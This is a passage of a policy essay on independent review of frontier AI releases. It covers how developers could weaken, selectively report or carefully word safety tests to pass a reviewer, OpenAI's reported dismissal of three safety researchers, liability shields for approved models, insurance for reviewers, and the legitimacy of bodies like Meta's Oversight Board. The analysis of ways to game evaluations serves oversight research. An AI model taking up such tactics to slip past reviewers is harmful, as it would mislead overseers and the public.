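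A company can also run tests that are unlikely to find anything. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) reviewed animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics oestrogen. Effects were found in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded ones. Some of the studies that found nothing had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, which is rather like testing a language model with poor prompts. In the invented biological-weapons case, the developer used weak prompts in good faith, but a veto would have given it a reason to use them on purpose. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a weak test was deliberate, because tests can be weak for innocent reasons, as some of Anthropic's were in 2024.

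Staff may report results orally, or word them with a regulator in mind. The American car-safety regulator can order a recall when a car has a defect, and in 2014 it fined General Motors $35 million for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. It also published a GM training presentation that advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An investigation that GM commissioned found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Fear of lawsuits probably mattered as much as fear of the regulator.

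Companies can also send documents through lawyers, because courts generally protect confidential legal advice. The US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails for this reason. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but did not punish it for this. The case was not about AI safety, but Google DeepMind belongs to the same company.

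Finally, a developer can word a threshold, or describe its model, so that the model falls below the threshold. The closest precedent is in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can veto new aircraft. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, new flight-control software for the 737 MAX. According to records that a congressional committee published, they worried that presenting it as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding the software, and two crashes then killed 346 people. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing did because they also write the thresholds.

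### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees may also become afraid to talk to reviewers. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The company had been looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack,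 in which Korbak was OpenAI's contact. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak said that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the company to remove it.

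OpenAI disputes their account, saying that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

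In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but the fear they describe is plausible even if the company acted properly. An employee who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz considers those rules an important early test.

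A developer's staff can become afraid to talk to reviewers even when the reviewers cannot block anything, as METR could not at OpenAI. A veto would make unguarded remarks riskier, and companies might control conversations with reviewers more tightly. But a law that created the veto could also forbid companies from punishing employees for answering the reviewer's questions.

### Ways to get the evidence anyway

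A legislature could make tests compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice regulators know too little for that, and the tests they require are narrow. American bicycle makers have to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test resistance to flames but not the toxicity of the smoke.

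The reviewer could instead treat a missing test as a failed one. In the numerical example, skipping the test would then guarantee a loss of 30, while running it would bring an expected loss of 2. This rule also works for tests that no statute mentions, as long as she tells the developer early enough which ones she expects.

Her own tests would help too, because not knowing about a danger doesn't protect the developer if she is likely to find it herself. If she has more than a two-in-three chance of finding it, the developer loses more than 2 on average by skipping the test, so it should run the test. However, Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, showed that testing by a regulator can displace testing by competitors, who want to get rivals' products blocked, and can make firms work less hard to comply. They suggest that in some industries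 a regulator should only verify evidence that competitors bring. AI developers could bring such evidence about rivals' models already on sale, but not before a model's first release.

Penalties for false statements deter lies but don't make anyone run a test. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it. Penalties for lying also have a mixed record. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial.

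Aviation has had more success with confidential reporting. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, about six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and told only their own company. The FAA set up a national reporting system the next year, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. People have since filed around two million reports, which is good evidence that they will describe their mistakes to somebody who cannot punish them. The number of accidents this has prevented is harder to estimate.

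A reporting system for AI developers could send employees' reports to a body that has no veto, separate from the one that does. Hiding who wrote the reports could be hard, because only a handful of people may know about a particular training run.

Leniency for whole companies has a weaker record. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections on 46 planes, then kept flying them for about a week while an FAA supervisor knowingly allowed it. The airline later paid $7.5 million.

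Lawmakers could also grant a legal privilege for self-criticism, which would keep a company's frank safety reviews out of court. In 1970 a federal court protected a hospital's internal review of a patient's death, but courts have been reluctant to extend that protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews on a ship, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them. Many American states have given some protection to companies' environmental audits, but a 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little evidence that these laws increased auditing. A privilege would not ease developers' fear of a hold unless it also kept documents from the reviewer, which would defeat the purpose of the review.

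### What a reviewer can demand

There is also a good argument that a veto would improve the evidence developers produce. If a developer needs outside approval, it has to persuade the reviewer, and sparse documentation counts against it. A developer that decides for itself can release a model without documenting anything.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, they had published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and had left 22 unpublished. The FDA, which can veto new drugs, therefore had far better records than doctors, who depended on what companies and researchers chose to publish.

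A company that chooses its own tests will try to persuade the reviewer while revealing as little as possible. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the full result. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that yields the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

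Suppose a reviewer thinks that 80% of models like this one are safe, and approves a model only if she is 95% sure it is safe. A developer that can design any test will choose one that every safe model passes and that catches about 79% of the dangerous ones, just enough to satisfy her. If she requires 99%, the test has to catch about 96% of the dangerous ones. If she only requires 80%, the developer doesn't need to test at all. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, similarly found that sellers who choose the test tend to prefer simple pass-or-fail ones, and that a higher standard can produce better information.

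Both the prosecutor and the developer in these examples have to report every result. A real developer could test a model ten times in private and submit only the best result. Drug companies find this harder, because they generally have to give the FDA their plan before they try an unapproved drug on patients in the United States. A charter like a monitoring board's, signed before testing, could also make selective reporting harder for AI developers, but the reviewer would need the developer's test logs to check whether the developer had followed the charter.

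## Whether outside approval should reduce a developer's liability

Developers might hand over their test logs more readily in return for some benefit, the most obvious being protection from lawsuits. The developer would accept a binding outside check, and if a model that passed the check later did harm, the developer would owe the victims less, or nothing.

Congress made a similar bargain after the attacks of September 2001. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company that sells anti-terrorism technology can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review the technology. If it passes, the company's liability after a terrorist attack is capped at the amount of insurance the department told it to buy. If it passes a stricter review, the company also gets a defence that victims can defeat only by showing that the company deliberately misled the department.

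Protection for AI developers could take four forms:

- *Full immunity.* Victims cannot sue the developer at all. From 1996 until 2024 Michigan came close to this for drugs that the FDA had approved, provided the maker had not withheld information from the agency.
- *A presumption of reasonable care.* The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the victims prove otherwise. Victims have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case anyway, so the presumption matters only if judges and juries demand stronger proof because of it.
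- *A cap on damages.* The Price-Anderson Act limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident to roughly $16 billion, which would come from insurance and a levy on every reactor owner.
- *Approval as evidence.* The jury hears that a reviewer approved the model and gives this whatever weight it likes.

### What each side gains

The main argument for liability protection is that it encourages developers to submit to review. This makes sense when review is voluntary, as it is under the SAFETY Act. But if the law forbids release without approval, developers have to submit anyway, and the public would give up some of its legal recourse in exchange for review it already gets. Protection might still help a compulsory scheme become law, because developers would lobby less hard against it.

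Protecting approved developers from liability also avoids judging the same decision twice. A reviewer weighs a model's dangers against its benefits before anyone knows how the release will turn out. A jury hears the case after a disaster, with the victims in the courtroom but not the people the model helped, so it may find the developer liable for a decision that was sensible at the time. A developer that can't predict what juries will do might withhold a useful model even after a competent reviewer has approved it.

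The best argument against full immunity for approved decisions is that a court often learns things the reviewer never knew, because it can make a company hand over its files. In the General Motors case, an engineer working for a dead driver's family found that the company had quietly redesigned the faulty ignition switch, a change the regulator had missed. Full immunity would remove this way of finding out what a developer hid. It would also leave victims without compensation unless a public fund paid them.

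### When the approved standard is too low

Suppose a reviewer approves a model with basic safeguards, which cost the developer 2 units. These leave a 1% chance of an accident that does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. Better safeguards would cost 5 and reduce the chance to 0.4%, for an expected harm of 4. They are worth adding because the total of safeguard costs and expected harm would fall from 12 to 9. The reviewer's standard is therefore too low, perhaps because she set it before the better safeguards existed.

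Without any protection, a court would find the developer careless if it used the basic safeguards and careful if it used the better ones. With the better safeguards, the developer's cost is therefore always 5. Its cost with the basic ones depends on what the approval does in court:

| Effect of approval | Expected payment after an accident | Developer's cost with basic safeguards | Developer's choice |
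|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Better |
| Evidence, and victims win 60% of the time | 600 | 2 + 6 = 8 | Better |
| Presumption, and victims win 20% of the time | 200 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Basic |
| Damages capped at 200 | 200 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Basic |
| Full immunity | 0 | 2 | Basic |

The better safeguards cost 3 more, so the developer buys them only if it expects to pay more than 300 after an accident. Capping its liability at 500 would not change its choice, and neither would a presumption in the developer's favor that victims overcame 40% of the time.

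If the reviewer had required the better safeguards, the developer could not have released the model without them, and it would have taken the same care under every liability rule. Reducing an approved developer's liability therefore does little harm to its incentives when the reviewer's standard is right, but AI reviewers work with immature tests and will often set the wrong standard.

Protection from liability also makes a lenient reviewer more valuable to a developer. Without protection, this developer would buy the better safeguards even if the reviewer didn't ask for them, so it gains nothing from her leniency. Under full immunity, her leniency saves it 3 on every release. Sexton already worries that verifiers paid by developers could become rubber stamps, and immunity would give developers another reason to want one.

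The example also shows why lawsuits can't replace a veto. A developer worth only 200 can't pay more than that in damages, so it will choose the basic safeguards even if the law gives it no protection. A reviewer with a veto could make it buy the better ones.

### What the Supreme Court has decided about medical products

In American negligence law, obeying a regulation counts in a company's favour but usually doesn't settle the case. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, says that a company can comply with a regulation and still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Federal law can override this rule, but three Supreme Court cases show that whether it does depends heavily on the kind of approval.

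In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had allowed the pacemaker to be sold after a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. Medtronic argued that federal law barred the lawsuit because it forbids states to add their own requirements for medical devices. The Court rejected that argument because the FDA had found only that the pacemaker was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and had not decided that its design was safe.

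*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. This device had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which examined safety directly and took about 1,200 hours on average. After approval, Medtronic needed the agency's permission to make changes affecting safety. The Court held that a state jury could not impose a different standard, though patients could still sue if a company had broken the FDA's requirements.

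In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a drug maker even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that carried a risk of gangrene, and a Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate. The Court reasoned that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA and had not shown that the agency would have rejected the change.

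The outcomes depended heavily on the statutes, because the law on devices restricts state requirements and the law on prescription drugs has no similar clause. But the Court's reasoning is useful for AI. A two-week review of a model is closer to the 20 hours in *Lohr* than to the 1,200 in *Riegel*. And an AI developer can usually add a filter or restrict access on its own, much as Wyeth could have changed its label. Protection like Medtronic's in *Riegel* would be easier to justify if the developer needed permission for every change, but then it could not quickly fix a fault it found after release.

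### What the AI bills offer

California came close to reducing developers' liability in exchange for outside approval. The early version of SB 813, its law on independent verification organizations, would have given the developer of a certified model a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, according to the bill trackers Plural Policy and BillTrack50.

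The law that the governor signed in September 2026 is much weaker. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the exact meaning of the audit clause is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer, because audit reports under California's companion law must list ways to fix any deficiencies, and a victim's lawyer could cite a fix that the developer had ignored.

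Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

In Congress, the main proposals add to developers' liability or leave it alone. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would license private verifiers, does not protect developers from liability. It would override some state rules on AI safety but preserve state laws that apply to everybody, which should include ordinary negligence law. In October, one of its authors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

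A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would let people sue developers for negligence, breach of warranty or strict liability, as Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. A presumption of reasonable care would be little use against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the developer was careful.

Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, outside review could increase a developer's liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. A reviewer's report on the agent's hacking skills would be good evidence that the developer knew, but the reviewer's approval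 of the safeguards would help show that they were reasonable.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would combine a duty of care with a government power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear whether a developer could use the government's decision not to block a model to prove it had met the duty. Leaving this unresolved in the bill would risk years of litigation like Medtronic's.

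Anthropic's June framework would rule out most of the bargain. It says that compliance with a federal scheme should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. ARI takes the same position in almost the same words. Neither objects to juries hearing that a developer complied. Anthropic's position carries some weight because the company would benefit from the protection it rejects, though it may also expect a reputation for safety to attract customers.

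### Suing the reviewer

In the invented case, suppose the developer adds the stronger safeguards, the reviewer approves the model, and someone still uses it to make a biological weapon. The victims might sue the reviewer as well as the developer, especially if the developer can't pay.

American courts have sometimes allowed such claims. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court held that a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher could sue Underwriters Laboratories, the private body that had tested and approved its design. Courts are more willing to impose liability for physical injury than for financial loss, so a safety reviewer faces more legal risk than an accountant who approves a company's books.

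Government reviewers have more protection. After a fire aboard a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that nobody could sue the FAA over how it had certified the aircraft, because deciding how closely to inspect was a policy choice. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court allowed a suit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without the test data their own rules required. A federal agency can therefore be liable for skipping a compulsory step, but usually not for a bad judgement.

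The FRONTIER Act would protect private verifiers more than that. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the verifier's documents until a judge had let the case proceed. A verifier that carelessly skipped a required test would be immune. If a model it had approved destroyed a billion dollars of property but injured nobody, the owners couldn't sue the verifier even for willful misconduct.

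The bill's June discussion draft also shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The sponsors' explanation of the current bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does not mention the immunity. The immunity deserves more attention because it leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only penalty for a verifier's careless work. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. That law also provides for a fund for people injured by the vaccines, but the bill does not provide for one.

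The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, shows why victims might want to sue a certifier. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and surgeons put them into hundreds of thousands of women. European law required PIP to get a private body's approval for its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV inspected PIP eight times in ten years and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP went bankrupt, so the women sought compensation from TÜV.

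Courts disagreed about whether TÜV owed patients anything. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product, but must act on evidence that the product may not comply. It left damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, but in a 2020 case it accepted that certifiers can be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came out.

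TÜV's job was to check PIP's quality system, not to certify that each implant was safe. Someone reviewing an AI developer may likewise approve only the developer's procedures while the public believes the model itself has been approved. A law that creates a reviewer should specify which of the two the reviewer is responsible for. It could also adopt the distinction from *Berkovitz* and make private reviewers liable for skipping required tests, but not for an honest misjudgement about a threshold.

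### Whether anyone would insure a reviewer

One strong argument for giving reviewers immunity is that nobody may be willing to do the job without it. A single successful claim for $1 billion would be many times what even METR could pay.

Insurance could solve this only if an insurer could set a price. Suppose a developer pays a reviewer $5 million a year, and the reviewer faces a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 billion claim. An insurer would need about $1 million a year to cover the expected loss. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of such a claim from a 1% chance, and at 1% the insurer would need $10 million, twice the reviewer's fee. The losses could also arrive together, because a flaw in one test might affect every model the reviewer had approved with it.

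Insurers would therefore probably sell her a policy that paid her lawyers and covered ordinary mistakes, but had a low limit and excluded catastrophes. Insurers are already cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. PIP's insurance also gave victims little protection, because it paid at most €10 million a year and applied only to implants fitted in France.

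A reviewer's insurer might also withdraw after the first disaster, while other developers still needed approvals. In September 2001, aviation insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were cancelling most war and terrorism cover, and governments had to step in to keep planes flying. If every AI release needed approval from a reviewer who had lost her insurance, the insurer's decision could stop all releases in the country.

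The developer could agree to pay any claims against the reviewer, but that agreement is worth little if the same catastrophe ruins the developer. It would also give the reviewer a financial reason to want the developer to prosper. A cap on the reviewer's liability is more promising. Under German law, the auditor of a listed company owes its client at most €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence, which is a risk an insurer can price. The law sets no limit for deliberate wrongdoing.

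Capping the reviewer's liability need not reduce the developer's. Developers earn most of the money from a release and control the model afterwards, so they should remain fully liable for the harm it does. For harm beyond what they can pay, Congress could require them to contribute to a common fund, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. If developers with weaker safeguards had to contribute more, the fund would also give developers a reason to exceed the approved standard.

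## Who would hold the outside body to account

A compensation fund would pay victims after a disaster, but it would give them no say in the release that caused it. If someone used the model in the invented case to make a biological weapon, most of the people in danger would never have bought anything from the developer, and few would have heard of the reviewer. This raises the question of what entitles the developer or the reviewer to decide how much risk those people bear.

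Accountability matters more as the reviewer's power grows. Anyone may publish an opinion about a model, and readers may ignore it, but a veto binds even people who disagree with it. Its holder therefore owes them a better justification for that power than being well informed.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

Political theorists usually justify power over other people by authorization, procedure or results. Power is justified by *authorization* when the people subject to a decision, or their representatives, gave the decision-maker the job and can take it away. It is justified by *procedure* when the decision-maker hears both sides, gives reasons and corrects mistakes, so that even the losers have grounds to accept the outcome. It is justified by *results* when people are better off under the decision-maker's choices than they would be otherwise. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called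 authorization "input" legitimacy and results "output" legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy for procedure.

A non-profit evaluator such as METR is weakest on authorization. Its donors chose to fund it and developers chose to give it access, but nobody exposed to the models chose it. It gives reasons, though redactions keep readers from checking some of them, and someone who thinks METR is wrong has nowhere to appeal. These weaknesses matter little while METR only writes reports. If it had a veto, its claim to that power would rest almost entirely on good results, and it has no record of vetoes.

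A company-created trust is also hard to hold to account. The public can't remove Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. The trustees work through directors and persuasion, so their results are hard to judge.

An industry body has the consent of its members, the companies creating the risk. Its procedure can be good, but appeals like those at FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, protect the firms being punished. A member of the public who thought an AI body had been too lenient would need a different kind of appeal. American courts may also object to companies governing their rivals. The body might serve the public well when a disaster would hurt every member, but less well when it would hurt only outsiders.

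A government agency has the best claim to authorization, because voters can replace the politicians who supervise it. However, they seldom vote on anything as specific as an AI threshold. The agency's procedure depends on the law it uses. Export controls, for example, gave Anthropic no ordinary appeal in June. The agency's results suffer if it lacks expert staff or if politicians misuse its power.

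None of this justifies leaving the decision with the developer, which bystanders haven't authorized either. A defender of a veto can add that refusing a release needs less justification than approving one, because a refusal leaves strangers as they were. But a refusal can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients whom a model's research might have helped.

### How likely the harm is, and how much is acceptable

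Suppose the developer and the reviewer agree that releasing a model would add a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a major attack. The developer would accept 1 in 1,000 in return for the benefits, while the reviewer would accept only 1 in 10,000. More testing can't settle this disagreement, and the reviewer's skill with prompts doesn't make her judgment of acceptable risk any better than the developer's. If they both accepted 1 in 1,000 but one estimated the chance at 1 in 5,000 and the other at 1 in 500, the dispute would be technical and her skill would be relevant.

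Judging value also means considering who bears the risk. A risk that users accept for themselves is easier to justify than an equal risk to people who gain nothing from the model.

This suggests that experts may make binding judgments about how likely a harm is, but not about how much of it is acceptable. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), warned against assuming that knowing better entitles people to rule. Newman and colleagues likewise want government, academia and civil society to deliberate over AI thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for unknowns. They would not count industry initiatives as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

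A threshold mixes the two questions. The one in the invented case depends on whether a model gives people "enough" help to cause harm on a "severe" scale. A trial can measure how much the model improves novices' performance, but it can't determine how much improvement is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even accepting a scientific claim involves a value judgement, because the evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. The reviewer trades false alarms against missed dangers when she decides how hard to test a model before calling it safe.

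A public authority could settle much of this in advance. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a planned reactor, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published figures for the nuclear risks it considered tolerable and invited comment. It suggested that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from a large industrial plant. A legislature could set similar limits for AI and decide who bears the burden of proof. Experts could then make binding findings about particular models.

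Experts would still have a lot of discretion, because nobody has statistics on AI-assisted attacks comparable to those on pump and valve failures. This weakens the argument, but it still supports giving experts a binding say on whether a model has crossed a threshold set by somebody accountable, provided they publish the value judgements they make. It gives less support to an expert veto over release itself. It also counts against the present arrangement, in which developers answer both questions.

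### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has had binding power over some of the company's decisions since 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other early members. Now a committee of the Board proposes candidates, the members vote, and trustees selected by Meta formally appoint them. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most, and can lose their seats early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for their rulings. Meta needs two thirds of the members to agree before it can take back a power it has given the Board, whereas AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks alone.

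Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which received an initial $130 million, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Meta can't take back what it has given if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to give more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. A month earlier, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* had reported that Meta was cutting the budget and might stop paying after 2028. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported that the Board wanted to work for other companies too, but that Meta had so far declined to move forward with the idea.

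Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. In September 2026, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video of a British local politician, which Meta had left up (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The Board can only advise on policy, and Meta has 60 days to answer publicly. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its American fact-checking programme, a far bigger decision than one about any single post, the Board could only criticise it.

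The Board has ruled on few posts. Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body* (2022) reported that users sent the Board more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, and that it published full decisions on 20 cases that year. It overturned Meta in 14 of them and took 83 days to decide, according to Ponemon Sullivan Report's *A million appeals for justice, and 14 cases overturned*. That is about one decision for every 55,000 appeals. Because the Board picks significant cases, its 70% overturn rate is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong in general. A European body that settles individual disputes handles far more cases, though platforms don't have to obey its decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts over 24,000 disputes in a year, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content.

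The Board has probably had more influence through its advice. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), and the Board says Meta has implemented 75% of them (*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*). An earlier figure of 74% included recommendations still in progress and work that Meta said it already did (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*). If the newer figure counts the same things, it exaggerates the Board's influence. The Board also has trouble checking what Meta has implemented, because Meta doesn't always share the necessary data, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*.

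Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms, though her title calls its promise of legitimacy empty. Both judgements seem fair. The members can rule against Meta without fear of losing their seats, but Facebook's users never authorized them.

### Why a model is not like a post

Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but no one can take back what an attacker has learned from a model. A ruling on a post mainly affects its author and readers, while a ruling on a model affects everyone who would use it and anyone its misuse might harm. A decision to release a model is therefore closer to the policy decisions on which Meta's Oversight Board can only advise.

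The Board also works too slowly for decisions about model releases. It aims to rule within 90 days of announcing a case, or 30 if the case is urgent, and Meta's own decision stands in the meantime. In the invented case, the model would have been on sale for weeks before a ruling. But there are only a few major releases a year, so an AI body could review all of them.

Readers can also usually look up the post, read the Board's reasons and make up their own minds. They can't do that with a dangerous model's test results, which makes it harder for a body that reviews AI developers to earn trust by working in the open.

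### What people ask of an outside body

The most common demand is for published reasons. The Board gives reasons for its rulings and may include dissents. An AI body would need to explain its approvals as well as its refusals, because approvals are what expose third parties to danger. The founding Board member who wrote in Just Security also wants such a body to report what happened to its recommendations and to warn of new risks without waiting for a complaint.

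A right of appeal is straightforward for a developer whose model the body has refused. People at risk would need a right to appeal against an approval, but nearly everyone could claim to be at risk. A law could limit this right to states or to recognised public-interest groups. No one outside the Board can hear an appeal against its rulings, although a majority of its members can send a draft ruling to a new panel.

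Term limits make it harder for a reviewer to grow comfortable with the company she reviews, but they also force out experts who are hard to replace. Allowing removal only for cause protects members who make unpopular rulings, but it also protects careless ones, because poor judgement is rarely misconduct. It is hard to keep reviewers both accountable and independent, since any power to discipline a reviewer can also be used to pressure her. Much depends on who holds that power. At Meta's Oversight Board, it belongs to trustees whom Meta selected.

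Affected groups also want a voice. Each standard Board panel includes someone from the region that the post mainly affects, and anyone may send comments, though commenters have no vote. Just Security still finds too many lawyers on the Board and too few members from outside North America and Europe. Appeals also come disproportionately from the United States and Canada, which accounted for 45% of them in 2022, according to Gizmodo.

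### A veto for the people exposed

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving vetoes to communities exposed to military and surveillance uses of AI. The vetoes would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. A body governing surveillance systems, for instance, would include people under surveillance, with as much power as the technical experts. A veto would require a specified trigger, such as a credible risk of military use or a breach of international law. Developers could appeal, and people who refused would be protected from retaliation. Universities and funders could introduce the vetoes without a new treaty by writing them into contracts and grants.

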